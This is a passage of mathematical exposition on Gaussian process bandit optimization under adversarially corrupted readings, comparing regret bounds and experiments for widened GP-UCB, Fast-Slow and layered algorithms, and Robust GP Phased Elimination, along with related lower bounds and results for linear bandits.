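The widened version of GP-UCB uses this interval and is otherwise unchanged:

$$x_t=\arg\max_x\;\tilde\mu_{t-1}(x)+\left(\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The regret proof for GP-UCB then goes through word for word with the wider interval. With $\lambda=1$, the standard deviations at the chosen inputs add up to at most $\sqrt{4T\gamma_T}$, so

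$$R_T\le 4\,(C+\beta_T)\sqrt{T\gamma_T}=O\!\left(C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}\right)+\text{the ordinary regret bound}.$$

If the goal is to find a single good input, the optimizer can report whichever of its chosen inputs had the highest widened lower bound when it was chosen. The shortfall of this input is at most $4(C+\beta_T)\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$. Bringing it below $\Delta$ takes on the order of $\gamma_T(\beta_T+C)^2/\Delta^2$ evaluations, so doubling a large corruption budget $C$ roughly quadruples the number of evaluations needed.

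The choice of $\lambda$ matters more here than in the ordinary problem. Without an adversary, the natural value is the true noise variance. With very precise sensors, though, this value is small, and the posterior mean follows every reading closely, including the false ones. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fit more robust, but if it is too large, the model hardly learns from any reading. Bogunovic and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ for mathematical convenience and do not claim it is the best value.

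### What the widening costs

In the two-input example, $\beta=2$ and $C=120$ give a confidence half-width of $122/\sqrt{n+1}$ at an input evaluated $n$ times. The upper bound of the worse input $b$ falls to 1.0, the true value of $a$, when

$$0.8+\frac{122}{\sqrt{n+1}}=1.0,\qquad\text{that is, when } n+1=610^2=372{,}100.$$

The optimizer may therefore need about 370,000 evaluations of $b$ before it can permanently stop choosing it, compared with 99 for plain GP-UCB without an adversary. The regret can reach about 74,000 instead of 20, even if nobody corrupts a reading. In return, an adversary who subtracts 0.3 from the first 400 readings at $a$ now has little effect on the regret. After a million rounds, the widened rule has a regret of about 27,000 with or without that attack, whereas plain GP-UCB under attack has a regret of about 200,000.

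The theoretical bound is far more pessimistic than this. For two unrelated inputs, $\gamma_T=\ln(1+T/2)$. Choosing $b$ every time gives a regret of $0.2\,T$, and the bound $4(C+\beta)\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ drops below that only after about 100 million rounds.

Much of the excess comes from the step $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\le C$. The two sides are equal only if the adversary uses the whole budget on one reading. If the adversary spreads it evenly over $n$ readings, then $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert=C/\sqrt n$. After 400 readings at $a$, each 0.3 too low, the posterior mean has moved by 0.3, but the lemma's bound on the shift is 6.

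This loss can be avoided when the options are unrelated, because a total corruption of $C$ moves the average of $n$ readings by at most $C/n$. Lykouris and colleagues widen their intervals by this amount when the budget is known. In the two-input example, the half-width would become about $2/\sqrt n+120/n$, which reaches 0.2 at $n=900$, so about 900 evaluations of $b$ would be enough instead of 370,000. With related inputs, an optimizer may never evaluate the same input twice, in which case there is no such average.

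Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, call the dependence on the budget in $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ multiplicative. Although this is a separate term in the bound, it multiplies $C$ by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. Once $C$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{T/\gamma_T}$, the bound is proportional to $T$ and gives no useful guarantee. Some growth in proportion to $C$ is unavoidable, but the 2020 analysis does not settle whether the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ is necessary. The 2022 paper replaces that factor with $\gamma_T^{3/2}$ by evaluating each chosen input many times.

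The widened rule did better in that paper's experiments than its bound would suggest. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues ran it for 50,000 evaluations on a random draw from a GP and on a robot-pushing task, each with 100 possible inputs and budgets of 50 and 100. They used five attacks:

- clipping and aggressive subtraction, both from Han and Scarlett;
- reversing the sign of the true value;
- reporting $-1$ whenever the optimizer picked one of the three best inputs;
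- doing the same for the five best inputs.

The regret of plain GP-UCB grew in proportion to the number of rounds under four of these attacks on the random function and two on the robot task. The widened rule withstood all of them, even when the attack started only after the optimizer had enough data to rule out at least one input. It also generally had lower regret than the 2022 paper's own algorithm, although that algorithm has a stronger guarantee.

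In these runs the rule added $0.1\,C$ to $\beta_t$ instead of $C$, because the full theoretical widening for the new algorithm had proved too conservative. The posterior-shift lemma does not cover a widening this small. The results are evidence that the rule withstands five particular attacks, each tested over ten trials, but an adversary who knew about the smaller constant might do better. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues suggest that the analysis of the widened rule may be loose and that a tighter analysis could give an additive bound.

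### Fast-Slow GP-UCB for a budget that is either $C$ or zero

Protecting every search against corruption is unattractive if most searches face no adversary, because the protection worsens the regret bound. Fast-Slow GP-UCB is designed to have the ordinary regret bound when there is no corruption and a bound proportional to $C$ when there is. It adapts an idea that Lykouris and colleagues developed for finitely many arms. The algorithm runs two copies of the optimizer, which keep separate data. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability $1/C$ and the fast copy otherwise.

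The fast copy's own confidence intervals make no allowance for corruption. The slow copy's intervals do, but only for a constant amount, since the average corruption that reaches it is at most $C\cdot 1/C=1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the total is no more than

$$3+B_0\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where $B_0$ limits the size of $f$ and of every single corruption. For $B_0=1$ and an overall failure probability of 0.01, the full proof assigns a fifth of that probability to this step, and the slow copy adds about 9.2 to its $\beta$ instead of $C$.

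Let $U_F(x)$ and $U_S(x)$ be the lowest upper bounds that the fast and slow copies have assigned to $x$ so far, and let $L_S(x)$ be the highest lower bound from the slow copy. The fast copy evaluates

$$x_t=\arg\max_x\;\min\{U_F(x),\,U_S(x)\}.$$

If $U_F(x)<L_S(x)$ at any input, the two copies' confidence intervals do not overlap there. Without corruption, both intervals contain $f(x)$ with high probability, so the lack of overlap indicates an attack. The algorithm then pools all its data and switches permanently to the rule whose bounds are widened by the full $C$.

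The test checks for a contradiction in only one direction. Where the adversary has pushed readings up, the fast copy's upper bound is too high, so the minimum is the slow copy's bound. Where the adversary has pushed readings down, the minimum would be the fast copy's bound even though it is too low, and the test is meant to detect this.

An attack may also go undetected, so the proof cannot rely on the switch. It shows instead that the fast copy never evaluates an input that the slow copy has ruled out. Suppose the slow copy's upper bound at $x$ lies below its lower bound at some other input $x'$. As long as there has been no contradiction,

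$$\min\{U_F(x),U_S(x)\}\le U_S(x)<L_S(x')\le\min\{U_F(x'),U_S(x')\},$$

and the fast copy prefers $x'$ to $x$.

For this to help, the slow copy must rule out bad inputs, and standard GP-UCB may never do so. In the two-input example without an adversary, the upper bound of $b$ stops falling at about 1.0, because GP-UCB then stops choosing $b$. The lower bound of $a$ stays below 1.0, so the two intervals never separate. Bogunovic and colleagues solve this by doubling the slow copy's interval widths when it chooses an input, but not when it rules inputs out. With $\beta=2$ for the ordinary width, the intervals in the example separate after about 180 evaluations of $b$ and 1,600 of $a$.

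In general, suppose an input $x$ falls short of the maximum by at least $\Delta$. After enough rounds, the slow copy has evaluated an input whose doubled interval at the time lay entirely within $\Delta/10$ of the maximum. Because the slow copy chose that input over $x$, the upper end of the doubled interval at $x$ was no higher. If that upper end was below the chosen input's whole interval, $x$ is already ruled out. Otherwise the doubled interval at $x$ reaches from within $\Delta/10$ of the maximum down to $f(x)$ or lower, so it is at least $0.9\Delta$ wide. Halving its width lowers the upper end by at least $0.225\Delta$, which is more than the $0.2\Delta$ width of the range around the maximum, so $x$ is ruled out. About $6{,}400\,\beta^2\gamma/\Delta^2$ uses of the slow copy suffice, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ taken at that time.

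The slow copy runs only once in $C$ rounds on average, and the fast copy can keep choosing a bad input until the slow copy rules it out. The regret bound under corruption is therefore about $C$ times the ordinary bound, up to logarithmic factors. Without corruption, the regret is within a constant factor of the ordinary bound.

The table gives approximate regret in the two-input example after a million rounds with $C=120$. The values are for an adversary that subtracts 0.3 from readings at $a$ until the budget runs out, and a slow copy that adds 9.2 to $\beta=2$.

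| Algorithm | No corruption | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GP-UCB | 20 | 200,000, and growing |
| GP-UCB widened by $C$ | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Fast-Slow GP-UCB | 450 | 110,000 |

Under attack, Fast-Slow GP-UCB takes about 550,000 rounds to detect the contradiction, because the slow copy needs roughly 3,200 readings at $a$ before its lower bound there exceeds the fast copy's upper bound of about 0.8. Until then, the fast copy chooses $b$ almost every time. With these numbers, Fast-Slow GP-UCB has the lower expected regret over the first million rounds if the probability of an attack is below about a quarter.

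### Why the adversary must not see the random choice

The proof relies on the hidden draw when it limits the corruption that reaches the slow copy. Let $x_t^{S}$ be the input that the slow copy would evaluate in round $t$. The history determines this input, so the adversary can work it out. But the adversary must fix the amount $c_t(x_t^{S})$ without knowing which copy will run. The expected corruption reaching the slow copy in that round is then $|c_t(x_t^{S})|/C$, and over all rounds it adds up to

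$$\frac1C\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t(x_t^{S})|\le\frac1C\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_x|c_t(x)|\le 1.$$

A concentration inequality for martingales (sums in which each step has mean zero given the earlier steps) limits how far the actual total can exceed this expectation. Each corruption is at most $B_0$ and the variances sum to at most $2B_0$, so the excess is at most $2+B_0\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

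The calculation fails at its first step if the adversary sees the draw. With $C=1{,}000$ and a million rounds, the slow copy gets about a thousand rounds. The adversary can leave the fast copy alone and subtract 1 from every reading the slow copy receives, for a total corruption of about 1,000. The slow copy's intervals allow for only 9.2. At an input with 500 of those readings, the half-width is about 0.5 and the error is 1, so the interval does not contain the true value.

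Hiding the draw does not help if only applied corruptions count against the budget. The adversary can then plan a false reading at $x_t^{S}$ in every round and use only about 1,000 of its budget, as long as the fast copy evaluates other inputs. Under the sum of maxima, the same plan would use a million.

### Layers for an unknown budget

Fast-Slow GP-UCB needs $C$ to set the probability of the slow copy and to widen the bounds after a contradiction. When $C$ is unknown, Bogunovic and colleagues use the scheme of Lykouris and colleagues, in which copy $\ell$, called layer $\ell$, runs with probability $2^{-\ell}$ (layer 1 also gets the small remainder). Any layer with $2^\ell\ge C$ receives an average corruption of at most 1, for the same reason as the slow copy. All layers widen their intervals by the same constant, which does not depend on $C$ and is about 12 for a million rounds, $B_0=1$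 and $\delta=0.01$.

Each layer keeps a set of inputs that could still be the maximum and chooses only from that set, again with doubled interval widths. As with finitely many arms, faster layers must drop any input that a slower layer rules out, so a misled fast layer can end up with no inputs. The algorithm then follows the choice of the next slower layer that has inputs left, and does not use the reading to update anything.

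The algorithm never identifies which layers are reliable. With $C=120$ and a million rounds there are 20 layers, and layer 7 is the fastest one whose intervals the proof can rely on, since $2^7=128$ exceeds $C$. It runs about 7,800 times. Layers 1 to 6, whose intervals may be wrong, account for 63 out of every 64 rounds. The proof bounds their regret only through the inputs that layer 7 has ruled out, just as it uses the slow copy to bound the regret of the fast one. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can find the exact maximizer within each set, although the sets can have complicated shapes. In practice one would probably restrict the search to a grid.

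The approach also works without Gaussian processes. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) applies layered sampling to functions known only to be Lipschitz, meaning that their values change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Each layer rules out whole regions of the domain, so its intervals must also allow for the difference between the function's value at the evaluated point and its values elsewhere in the region. Here too, the adversary must not know the current choice.

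The table sets out what the optimizer needs in each case and what it gets. Constants and most logarithmic factors are left out.

| | Widened GP-UCB | Fast-Slow GP-UCB | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of $C$ | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Adversary may see the choice | Yes | No | No |
| Regret without corruption | $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ + ordinary bound | Ordinary bound | Ordinary bound × $\log T$ |
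| Regret with corruption | $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ + ordinary bound | $C$ × ordinary bound | $C$ × ordinary bound |

Not knowing $C$ worsens the bound by only logarithmic factors relative to Fast-Slow GP-UCB, but by more relative to the widened rule. The ordinary bound contains the term $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, and multiplying it by $C$ gives $C\gamma_T\sqrt T$, which is larger than the widened rule's $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

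The proof for the layers actually gives something better than the theorem. The unreliable layers do up to about $C$ times as many evaluations as the reliable one, but their shortfall per round shrinks as the reliable layer collects data. Summed over all rounds, their regret is of order

$$\sqrt C\times\text{the ordinary bound}+B_0C,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues round $\sqrt C$ up to $C$ to get a simpler statement. For Fast-Slow GP-UCB this loses little, since a switch to the widened rule brings in a term proportional to $C$ anyway. The layered algorithm never switches, so the sharper form applies to its whole regret. Ignoring logarithms, it is then smaller than the widened rule's bound whenever $C$ exceeds $\gamma_T$. For large budgets, the real price of not knowing $C$ is therefore the restriction on the adversary, who must not see the draw and must pay for corruptions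 at inputs that the optimizer never visits.

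## Repeating evaluations to dilute corruption

Suppose the optimizer in the two-input example has evaluated $a$ 2,400 times, and the adversary has used the whole budget of 120 on those readings. The average at $a$ is then wrong by at most $120/2400=0.05$. At the same input, the widened GP-UCB rule allows for a shift of $120/\sqrt{2401}\approx 2.45$, 49 times as much.

An optimizer can only exploit this if it returns to the same inputs, and on a large domain GP-UCB may never do so. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues designed their 2022 algorithm, Robust GP Phased Elimination, to evaluate a small number of inputs many times each. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

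$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C\gamma_T^{3/2}.$$

The corruption budget now multiplies a power of the information gain instead of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. This is a large improvement for smooth functions, because $\gamma_T$ grows much more slowly than $T$.

### How Robust GP Phased Elimination works

The algorithm runs in epochs, where epoch $h$ has planned length $l_h=2^{h+1}$ (2, 4, 8 and so on). It keeps a set of candidate inputs that could still maximize the function, and each epoch shrinks this set.

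At the start of an epoch, the algorithm plans $l_h$ evaluations before running any of them, each time picking the candidate with the largest posterior standard deviation, as most recently computed. It needs no readings for this, since the variance depends only on where the evaluations take place. It deliberately recomputes the variances only when the determinant $\det(\mathbf I+\lambda^{-1}\mathbf K_t)$ has grown by more than a factor $\eta>1$ since the last update, and until then it keeps picking the same input.

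Half the logarithm of this determinant is the information that the planned evaluations would yield about $f$. The algorithm therefore switches to another input only after gaining at least $\tfrac12\ln\eta$ of information. The total cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, so the plan contains at most about $2\gamma_T/\ln\eta$ different inputs, however long the epoch is. With two unrelated inputs $a$ and $b$, $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=2$, the algorithm picks $a$ twice and $b$ twice, then each four times in a row, then each eight times, and so on.

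A small amount of corruption could still distort the results for an input that appears only a few times in the plan. The algorithm therefore evaluates every planned input at least $\psi l_h$ times, where $\psi=\ln\eta/(2\gamma_T)$. With $\gamma_T=25$ and $\eta=e$, the plan contains at most 50 inputs, and the number of evaluations of each is at least 2% of the planned length. For a planned length of 4,096, each input gets at least 82 evaluations, and the total is at most about 8,200. In general, an epoch is at most three times as long as planned.

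The algorithm computes the posterior mean and standard deviation using only the readings from this epoch. It then drops every candidate whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower confidence bound, doubles the planned epoch length and starts again.

Throwing away the earlier readings looks wasteful, but it allows narrower intervals. The algorithm settles all the inputs of an epoch before taking the first reading, so the ordinary part of the interval can use

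$$\beta_h=B+\frac{s}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal X|}{\delta_h}},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of inputs in the domain and $\delta_h$ is the failure probability assigned to epoch $h$. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas the $\beta_t$ of GP-UCB contains $\sqrt{\gamma_{t-1}}$. On a continuous domain, one can use a very fine grid.

Before computing the posterior mean, the algorithm replaces each reading with the average of all readings at the same input. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues call this a non-standard estimator, but it equals the ordinary posterior mean because readings at the same input have equal weights. Repeating the evaluations protects against corruption, and averaging them only makes this easier to see in the proof.

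The algorithm must be given both $C$ and $T$, but it tolerates an adversary that sees each chosen input before corrupting the reading. Only the corruptions actually applied count against the budget.

### Deriving the additive bound

Take $\lambda=1$, and let $u$ be the number of evaluations in an epoch and $u_{\min}$ the smallest number at any evaluated input. The adversary can move the average at an input by at most $C/u_{\min}$. If $w(x')$ is the weight of a reading at $x'$ in the posterior mean at $x$, and $u(x')$ the number of readings there, then

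$$|\tilde\mu(x)-\mu(x)|\;\le\;\frac{C}{u_{\min}}\sum_{x'}u(x')\,|w(x')|\;\le\;\frac{C\sqrt u}{u_{\min}}\,\sigma(x).$$

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact, from the posterior-shift lemma, that the Euclidean norm of the weights is at most $\sigma(x)$. The older allowance was $C\sigma(x)$, and repetition divides it by $u_{\min}/\sqrt u$. With 2,400 evaluations at each of the two inputs, the allowance falls from 2.45 to 0.07.

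Next comes the uncertainty that remains at the end of an epoch. The plan always picked the input that looked most uncertain, so no candidate can end up more uncertain than the average pick was. Up to a factor $\sqrt\eta$ for the outdated variances, this gives

$$\max_x\sigma(x)\le\sqrt{\frac{3\eta\gamma_T}{l_h}}.$$

If the confidence bounds hold, the best input always survives, and any other survivor falls short of it by at most four half-widths:

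$$4\left(\beta_h+\frac{C\sqrt u}{\psi l_h}\right)\sqrt{\frac{3\eta\gamma_T}{l_h}}.$$

The next epoch has at most $6l_h$ evaluations. Multiplying by this number makes the $\beta_h$ part of order $\beta_h\sqrt{l_h\gamma_T}$, which never exceeds $\beta_h\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. In the corruption part, $u$ is at most $3l_h$ and $1/\psi$ is proportional to $\gamma_T$, so the epoch length cancels and leaves $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$. Each of the at most $\log_2T$ epochs contributes the same amount because the algorithm has no information about how much of the budget the adversary has already used.

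For $T=10{,}000$ and $\gamma_T=25$ the ordinary regret $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ is 500. Without constants and logarithms, the corruption terms compare as follows.

| | Corruption term | Reaches the ordinary regret at | Reaches $T$ at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened GP-UCB, $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $500\,C$ | $C=1$ | $C=20$ |
| Repeated evaluations, $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | $125\,C$ | $C=4$ | $C=80$ |

The comparison leaves out factors that outweigh a fourfold gain. The number of epochs alone contributes a factor of about 13. With the constants in the proof and $\eta=e$, the new corruption term is about $390{,}000\,C$, compared with $2{,}000\,C$ for the widened rule. The new bound's advantage is that it grows more slowly with $T$, but if $\gamma_T$ stayed at 25, $T$ would have to reach about two billion before the new bound became the smaller one.

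The algorithm performs better than the constants in its bound would imply. In the two-input example with a million rounds, $C=120$ and $\beta=2$, it stops choosing $b$ after about 131,000 evaluations, and its regret then stays at about 10,000. This holds with or without an adversary who subtracts 0.3 from readings at $a$. The widened GP-UCB rule has a regret of about 27,000 after a million rounds and still occasionally chooses $b$.

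### A sharper step in the proof

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues leave open how far the factor $\gamma_T^{3/2}$ can be improved. A short calculation with their lemmas suggests that it can be reduced to $\gamma_T$.

The loss occurs where the proof lets the adversary move the average at every input by $C/u_{\min}$, as if the whole budget were available at each input at once. One can bound the weight of each reading instead. A reading at $x'$ enters the posterior mean at $x$ with a weight equal to the posterior covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, divided by $\lambda$. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so for $\lambda=1$

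$$|\tilde\mu(x)-\mu(x)|\le C\,\sigma(x)\max_{x'}\sigma(x')\le\frac{3\eta\,C\gamma_T}{l_h}.$$

The maximum runs over the evaluated inputs, all of which are candidates. Multiplying by the length of the next epoch gives a term of order $C\gamma_T$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C\gamma_T$ up to logarithms. In the table above, $125\,C$ would become $25\,C$. An algorithm that used this allowance in the two-input example would drop $b$ much sooner and end with a regret of about 1,300.

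The calculation does not depend on the minimum number of evaluations or the switching rule. Corruption has limited effect on the estimate because no single reading has much weight. This can be achieved by repeating evaluations at one input or by collecting many readings at related inputs nearby.

### Experiments

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues tested their algorithm and the widened GP-UCB rule on the same random function and robot-pushing task, against the same five attacks.

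The new algorithm withstood all five attacks on both functions and had one candidate left by the end of the 13th epoch. It did about as well when the attack began only after the algorithm had dropped its first candidate. In two of these trials, both on the robot task with a budget of 100, the last remaining candidate was slightly worse than the best input. In both, the attack reported $-1$ for the five best remaining inputs.

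However, the tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. As with the widened GP-UCB rule, the experiments used a scaled-down widening, adding only $0.1\,C/\sqrt u$ to $\beta_h$. For $C=100$ and an epoch of 10,000 evaluations, that adds 0.1 to a $\beta_h$ of 4 or 6, too little to matter much. The experiments also set $\psi=0.5$, which makes the algorithm use at least half the planned length on every input it selects. The theorem's value for the random function is about 0.001. The results therefore support heavy repetition as a defence, at least against these five attacks, but provide little evidence about the widened intervals.

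One reason why the widened GP-UCB rule usually had lower regret may be that the random function is a poor place to look for the new algorithm's advantage. Neighbouring points on its $10\times10$ grid have a kernel value of only about 0.1, so the problem is close to one with 100 unrelated inputs. The information gain after 50,000 evaluations is then about 310, and

$$C\gamma_T^{3/2}\approx 5{,}500\,C,\qquad C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}\approx 3{,}900\,C.$$

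The 2022 bound is smaller than the old one only if $\gamma_T<\sqrt T$, where $\sqrt T$ is about 224 here. The algorithm probably also performs worse because it discards its readings after every epoch and, within an epoch, allocates evaluations by uncertainty, however bad an input looks. Earlier experiments with phased elimination on linear functions had shown similar practical weaknesses.

### Lower bounds

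No algorithm can avoid a regret of order $C$. Lykouris and colleagues showed this for unrelated inputs with an example of two arms that look identical for the first $C$ rounds. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett proved the same in 2020 for functions whose norm is at most $B$, if $B$ is larger than some constant.

Cai and Scarlett show that deterministic algorithms must do worse than this, even if they know $C$ and the evaluations are noiseless. For example, suppose the domain is divided into 100 regions, and $f$ is zero except for a peak of height 0.2 in one of them. The adversary has a corruption budget of 20 and reports zero wherever the optimizer evaluates $f$. Outside the peak's region, this uses none of the budget because the true value is already zero. Inside it, each evaluation uses at most 0.2, so the budget lasts for at least 100 evaluations in that region.

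A deterministic optimizer follows a predictable sequence of inputs as long as it sees only zeros. If it makes 10,000 evaluations, at least one of the 100 regions gets no more than 100 of them. If the peak is in that region, the adversary can hide it until the end, and the optimizer loses 0.2 in at least 9,900 rounds, for a regret of at least 1,980. This is about $C$ times the number of regions, because the optimizer has to evaluate every region where the peak could be often enough to exhaust the adversary's budget.

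With $M$ regions and a peak of height $\Delta$, the argument gives a regret of order $CM$ for $T=CM/\Delta$. The norm bound determines how large $M$ can be. A narrow peak has a larger norm than a wide one of the same height, so more peaks fit into the domain when they are low. For the squared exponential kernel $M$ is of order $(\log\frac1\Delta)^{d/2}$, and for the Matérn kernel it is of order $(B/\Delta)^{d/\nu}$. Solving for $\Delta$ in the Matérn case, with $B$ constant, gives

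$$\Delta\approx\left(\frac CT\right)^{\frac{\nu}{d+\nu}},\qquad R_T\gtrsim T\Delta=C^{\frac{\nu}{d+\nu}}\,T^{\frac{d}{d+\nu}}.$$

The peaks never fall exactly to zero, so the full proof shows that the values of all $M$ functions at any input add up to at most a constant times $\Delta$. Hiding a function therefore takes little corruption on average, and the budget is large enough for at least half of the functions. Cai and Scarlett require $C$ to be at least a constant and smaller than $T$ by a factor of some power of $T$. They suggest that adding noise to the construction might strengthen the result.

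The theorem applies to widened GP-UCB and Robust GP Phased Elimination because both are deterministic. Randomizing would help if the adversary had to choose the corruption before the draw and the largest corruption at any input counted against its budget. Hiding the peak would then take 0.2 from the budget of 20 in every round, exhausting it after 100 rounds. Randomizing does not defeat this attack if the adversary sees the optimizer's choice and only applied corruptions count, because one can fix the optimizer's random draws beforehand and apply the same argument to the resulting sequence.

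The table compares the corruption terms, omitting constants and logarithmic factors that do not depend on $d$. The lower bound for the linear kernel comes from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*.

| Kernel | Lower bound | $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | $C\gamma_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $dC$ | $d^{3/2}C$ | $dC$ |
| Squared exponential | $(\log T)^{d/2}C$ | $(\log T)^{3d/2}C$ | $(\log T)^{d}C$ |
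| Matérn | $C^{\frac{\nu}{d+\nu}}T^{\frac{d}{d+\nu}}$ | $C\,T^{\frac{3d}{4\nu+2d}}$ | $C\,T^{\frac{d}{2\nu+d}}$ |

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues call their bound near-optimal for the squared exponential kernel because it differs from the lower bound only by powers of $\log T$. With $d=2$ and $T=10{,}000$, however, the lower bound is about $9\,C$ and the upper bound about $780\,C$.

### The gap for the Matérn kernel

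For rougher functions, the upper and lower bounds differ by a power of $T$. For example, when $d=2$, $\nu=2.5$ and the budget is $C=T^{0.4}$ (about 250 for a million rounds), the information gain is of order $T^{2/7}$ and the ordinary regret is about $T^{0.64}$.

| Bound | Growth | At $T=10^6$, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $T^{0.67}$ | 10,000 |
| $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | $T^{0.83}$ | 94,000 |
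| $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $T^{1.04}$ | More than $T$ |

Repeating evaluations gives a useful guarantee where the widened GP-UCB rule does not, but the upper bound is still nine times the lower bound. The sharper term $C\gamma_T$ would reduce the upper bound to $T^{0.69}$, or about 13,000.

A larger $\lambda$ might remove the rest. It gives every reading less weight, which limits the damage from corruption, but it also pulls the fit more strongly toward zero. Carrying a general $\lambda\ge1$ through the calculation above gives a regret of order

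$$B\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma}+C\gamma,\qquad \gamma\approx(T/\lambda)^{2/7},$$

up to logarithms. Both terms equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\lambda$ is about $T^{1/15}$, which is the growth rate of the lower bound. This is only a sketch, but it suggests that the lower bound is close to the truth and that the upper bound can come down.

Results for Lipschitz functions are similar. When the optimizer knows $C$ and the adversary sees its choice, *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* obtains an ordinary regret of order $T^{1-1/(d_z+2)}$ up to logarithms, where the zooming dimension $d_z$ measures how much of the domain is nearly optimal. Corruption adds a term of order $(C\,T^{d_z})^{1/(d_z+1)}$, and the paper gives a matching lower bound. The corruption term has the same form as Cai and Scarlett's Matérn bound with $\nu=1$, and in both cases doubling $C$ less than doubles the regret.

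### Linear functions

For linear functions, the dependence of regret on a known corruption budget is settled up to logarithmic factors. With $d$ unrelated inputs, the hidden-peak argument has $M=d$ and gives a lower bound of order $dC$. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proved this bound and came within a factor of $\sqrt d$ of it with an elimination algorithm that was a model for the kernel version. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, He and colleagues closed the gap in 2022 with regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC$. Their algorithm gives less weight to more uncertain readings, so a reading in a poorly explored direction cannot move the estimate too far. Later work extended this weighting to nonlinear functions.

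One can also approximate the kernel problem by a linear one. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues select inputs greedily until a linear combination of $D$ basis functions can approximate every function that satisfies the norm bound, and then run the linear elimination algorithm in $D$ dimensions. This works about as well as their main algorithm for the squared exponential kernel, but it needs too many dimensions for the Matérn kernel. With $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, one choice of $D$ is about $T^{0.4}$, whereas $\gamma_T$ is about $T^{0.29}$. The regret is then of order $T^{0.7}+C\,T^{0.6}$ instead of $T^{0.64}+C\,T^{0.43}$.

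The 2026 results address harder versions of the linear problem. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu let one adversary change the objective from round to round while another corrupts the readings after seeing the chosen action. Algorithms for changing objectives usually estimate an action's reward by dividing the reading by the probability of choosing that action. If this probability is 0.01, a corruption of 1 moves the estimate by 100. An adversary who sees the chosen action can corrupt only the rounds in which the algorithm picks an unlikely one.

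The algorithm of Di and Gu avoids the division. It assigns each action a radius, which limits how strongly a corrupted reading can affect the estimates and never decreases. For $K$ actions, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$ up to logarithms, so the corruption term matches the lower bound. On a general compact set of actions, a fine grid gives $d\sqrt T+dC$, which improves on the previous best bound of $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$, by Liu and colleagues. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm with the same rate.

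Corruption can also affect the record of what an action costs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study a learner with limited resources, such as an advertiser with a fixed budget. If the records repeatedly show an expensive advertisement as cheap, the learner overestimates the advertisement's value and loses track of how much money is left. Given an upper limit $\Gamma$ on the combined corruption of rewards and costs, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T+\Gamma$ if its choices produce sufficiently varied data. If it has to force exploration to get such data, the bound becomes $T^{2/3}+\Gamma\,T^{1/3}$, in which the corruption term also grows with $T$.

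### When the budget is unknown

All the additive kernel bounds above require the optimizer to know $C$ or an upper limit on it. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues expect that their algorithm can be extended to an unknown $C$ but do not attempt it.

An adversary who sees the choice limits what such an extension can achieve. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) restates a result that He and colleagues proved for linear functions without noise, and extends it to Gaussian noise. Suppose an algorithm does not know $C$ and has an expected regret of at most $R_T$ on every uncorrupted problem, where $R_T$ is sublinear. Then an adversary with a budget of order $R_T/d$ can force it into regret proportional to $T$.

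With $d=10$ and a million rounds, an algorithm with the usual regret $d\sqrt T=10{,}000$ fails in this way at a corruption budget $C$ of about 1,000, ignoring constants. If it had known $C$, its regret bound would have been $d\sqrt T+dC=20{,}000$. An algorithm that does not know $C$ can tolerate more corruption only by accepting more regret when there is no corruption. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* also gives a lower bound for an unknown budget and an adversary who sees the algorithm's choice.

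The restriction is weaker if the adversary must choose the corruption before the draw. General-purpose methods can then run several versions of an algorithm, each tuned to a different corruption budget, and learn which to trust. These methods work only if the corruption is fixed before the draw that selects the version and the budget is based on the largest corruption at any input. The layered algorithm for kernels relies on the same two conditions.

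### Kernel methods for a changing objective

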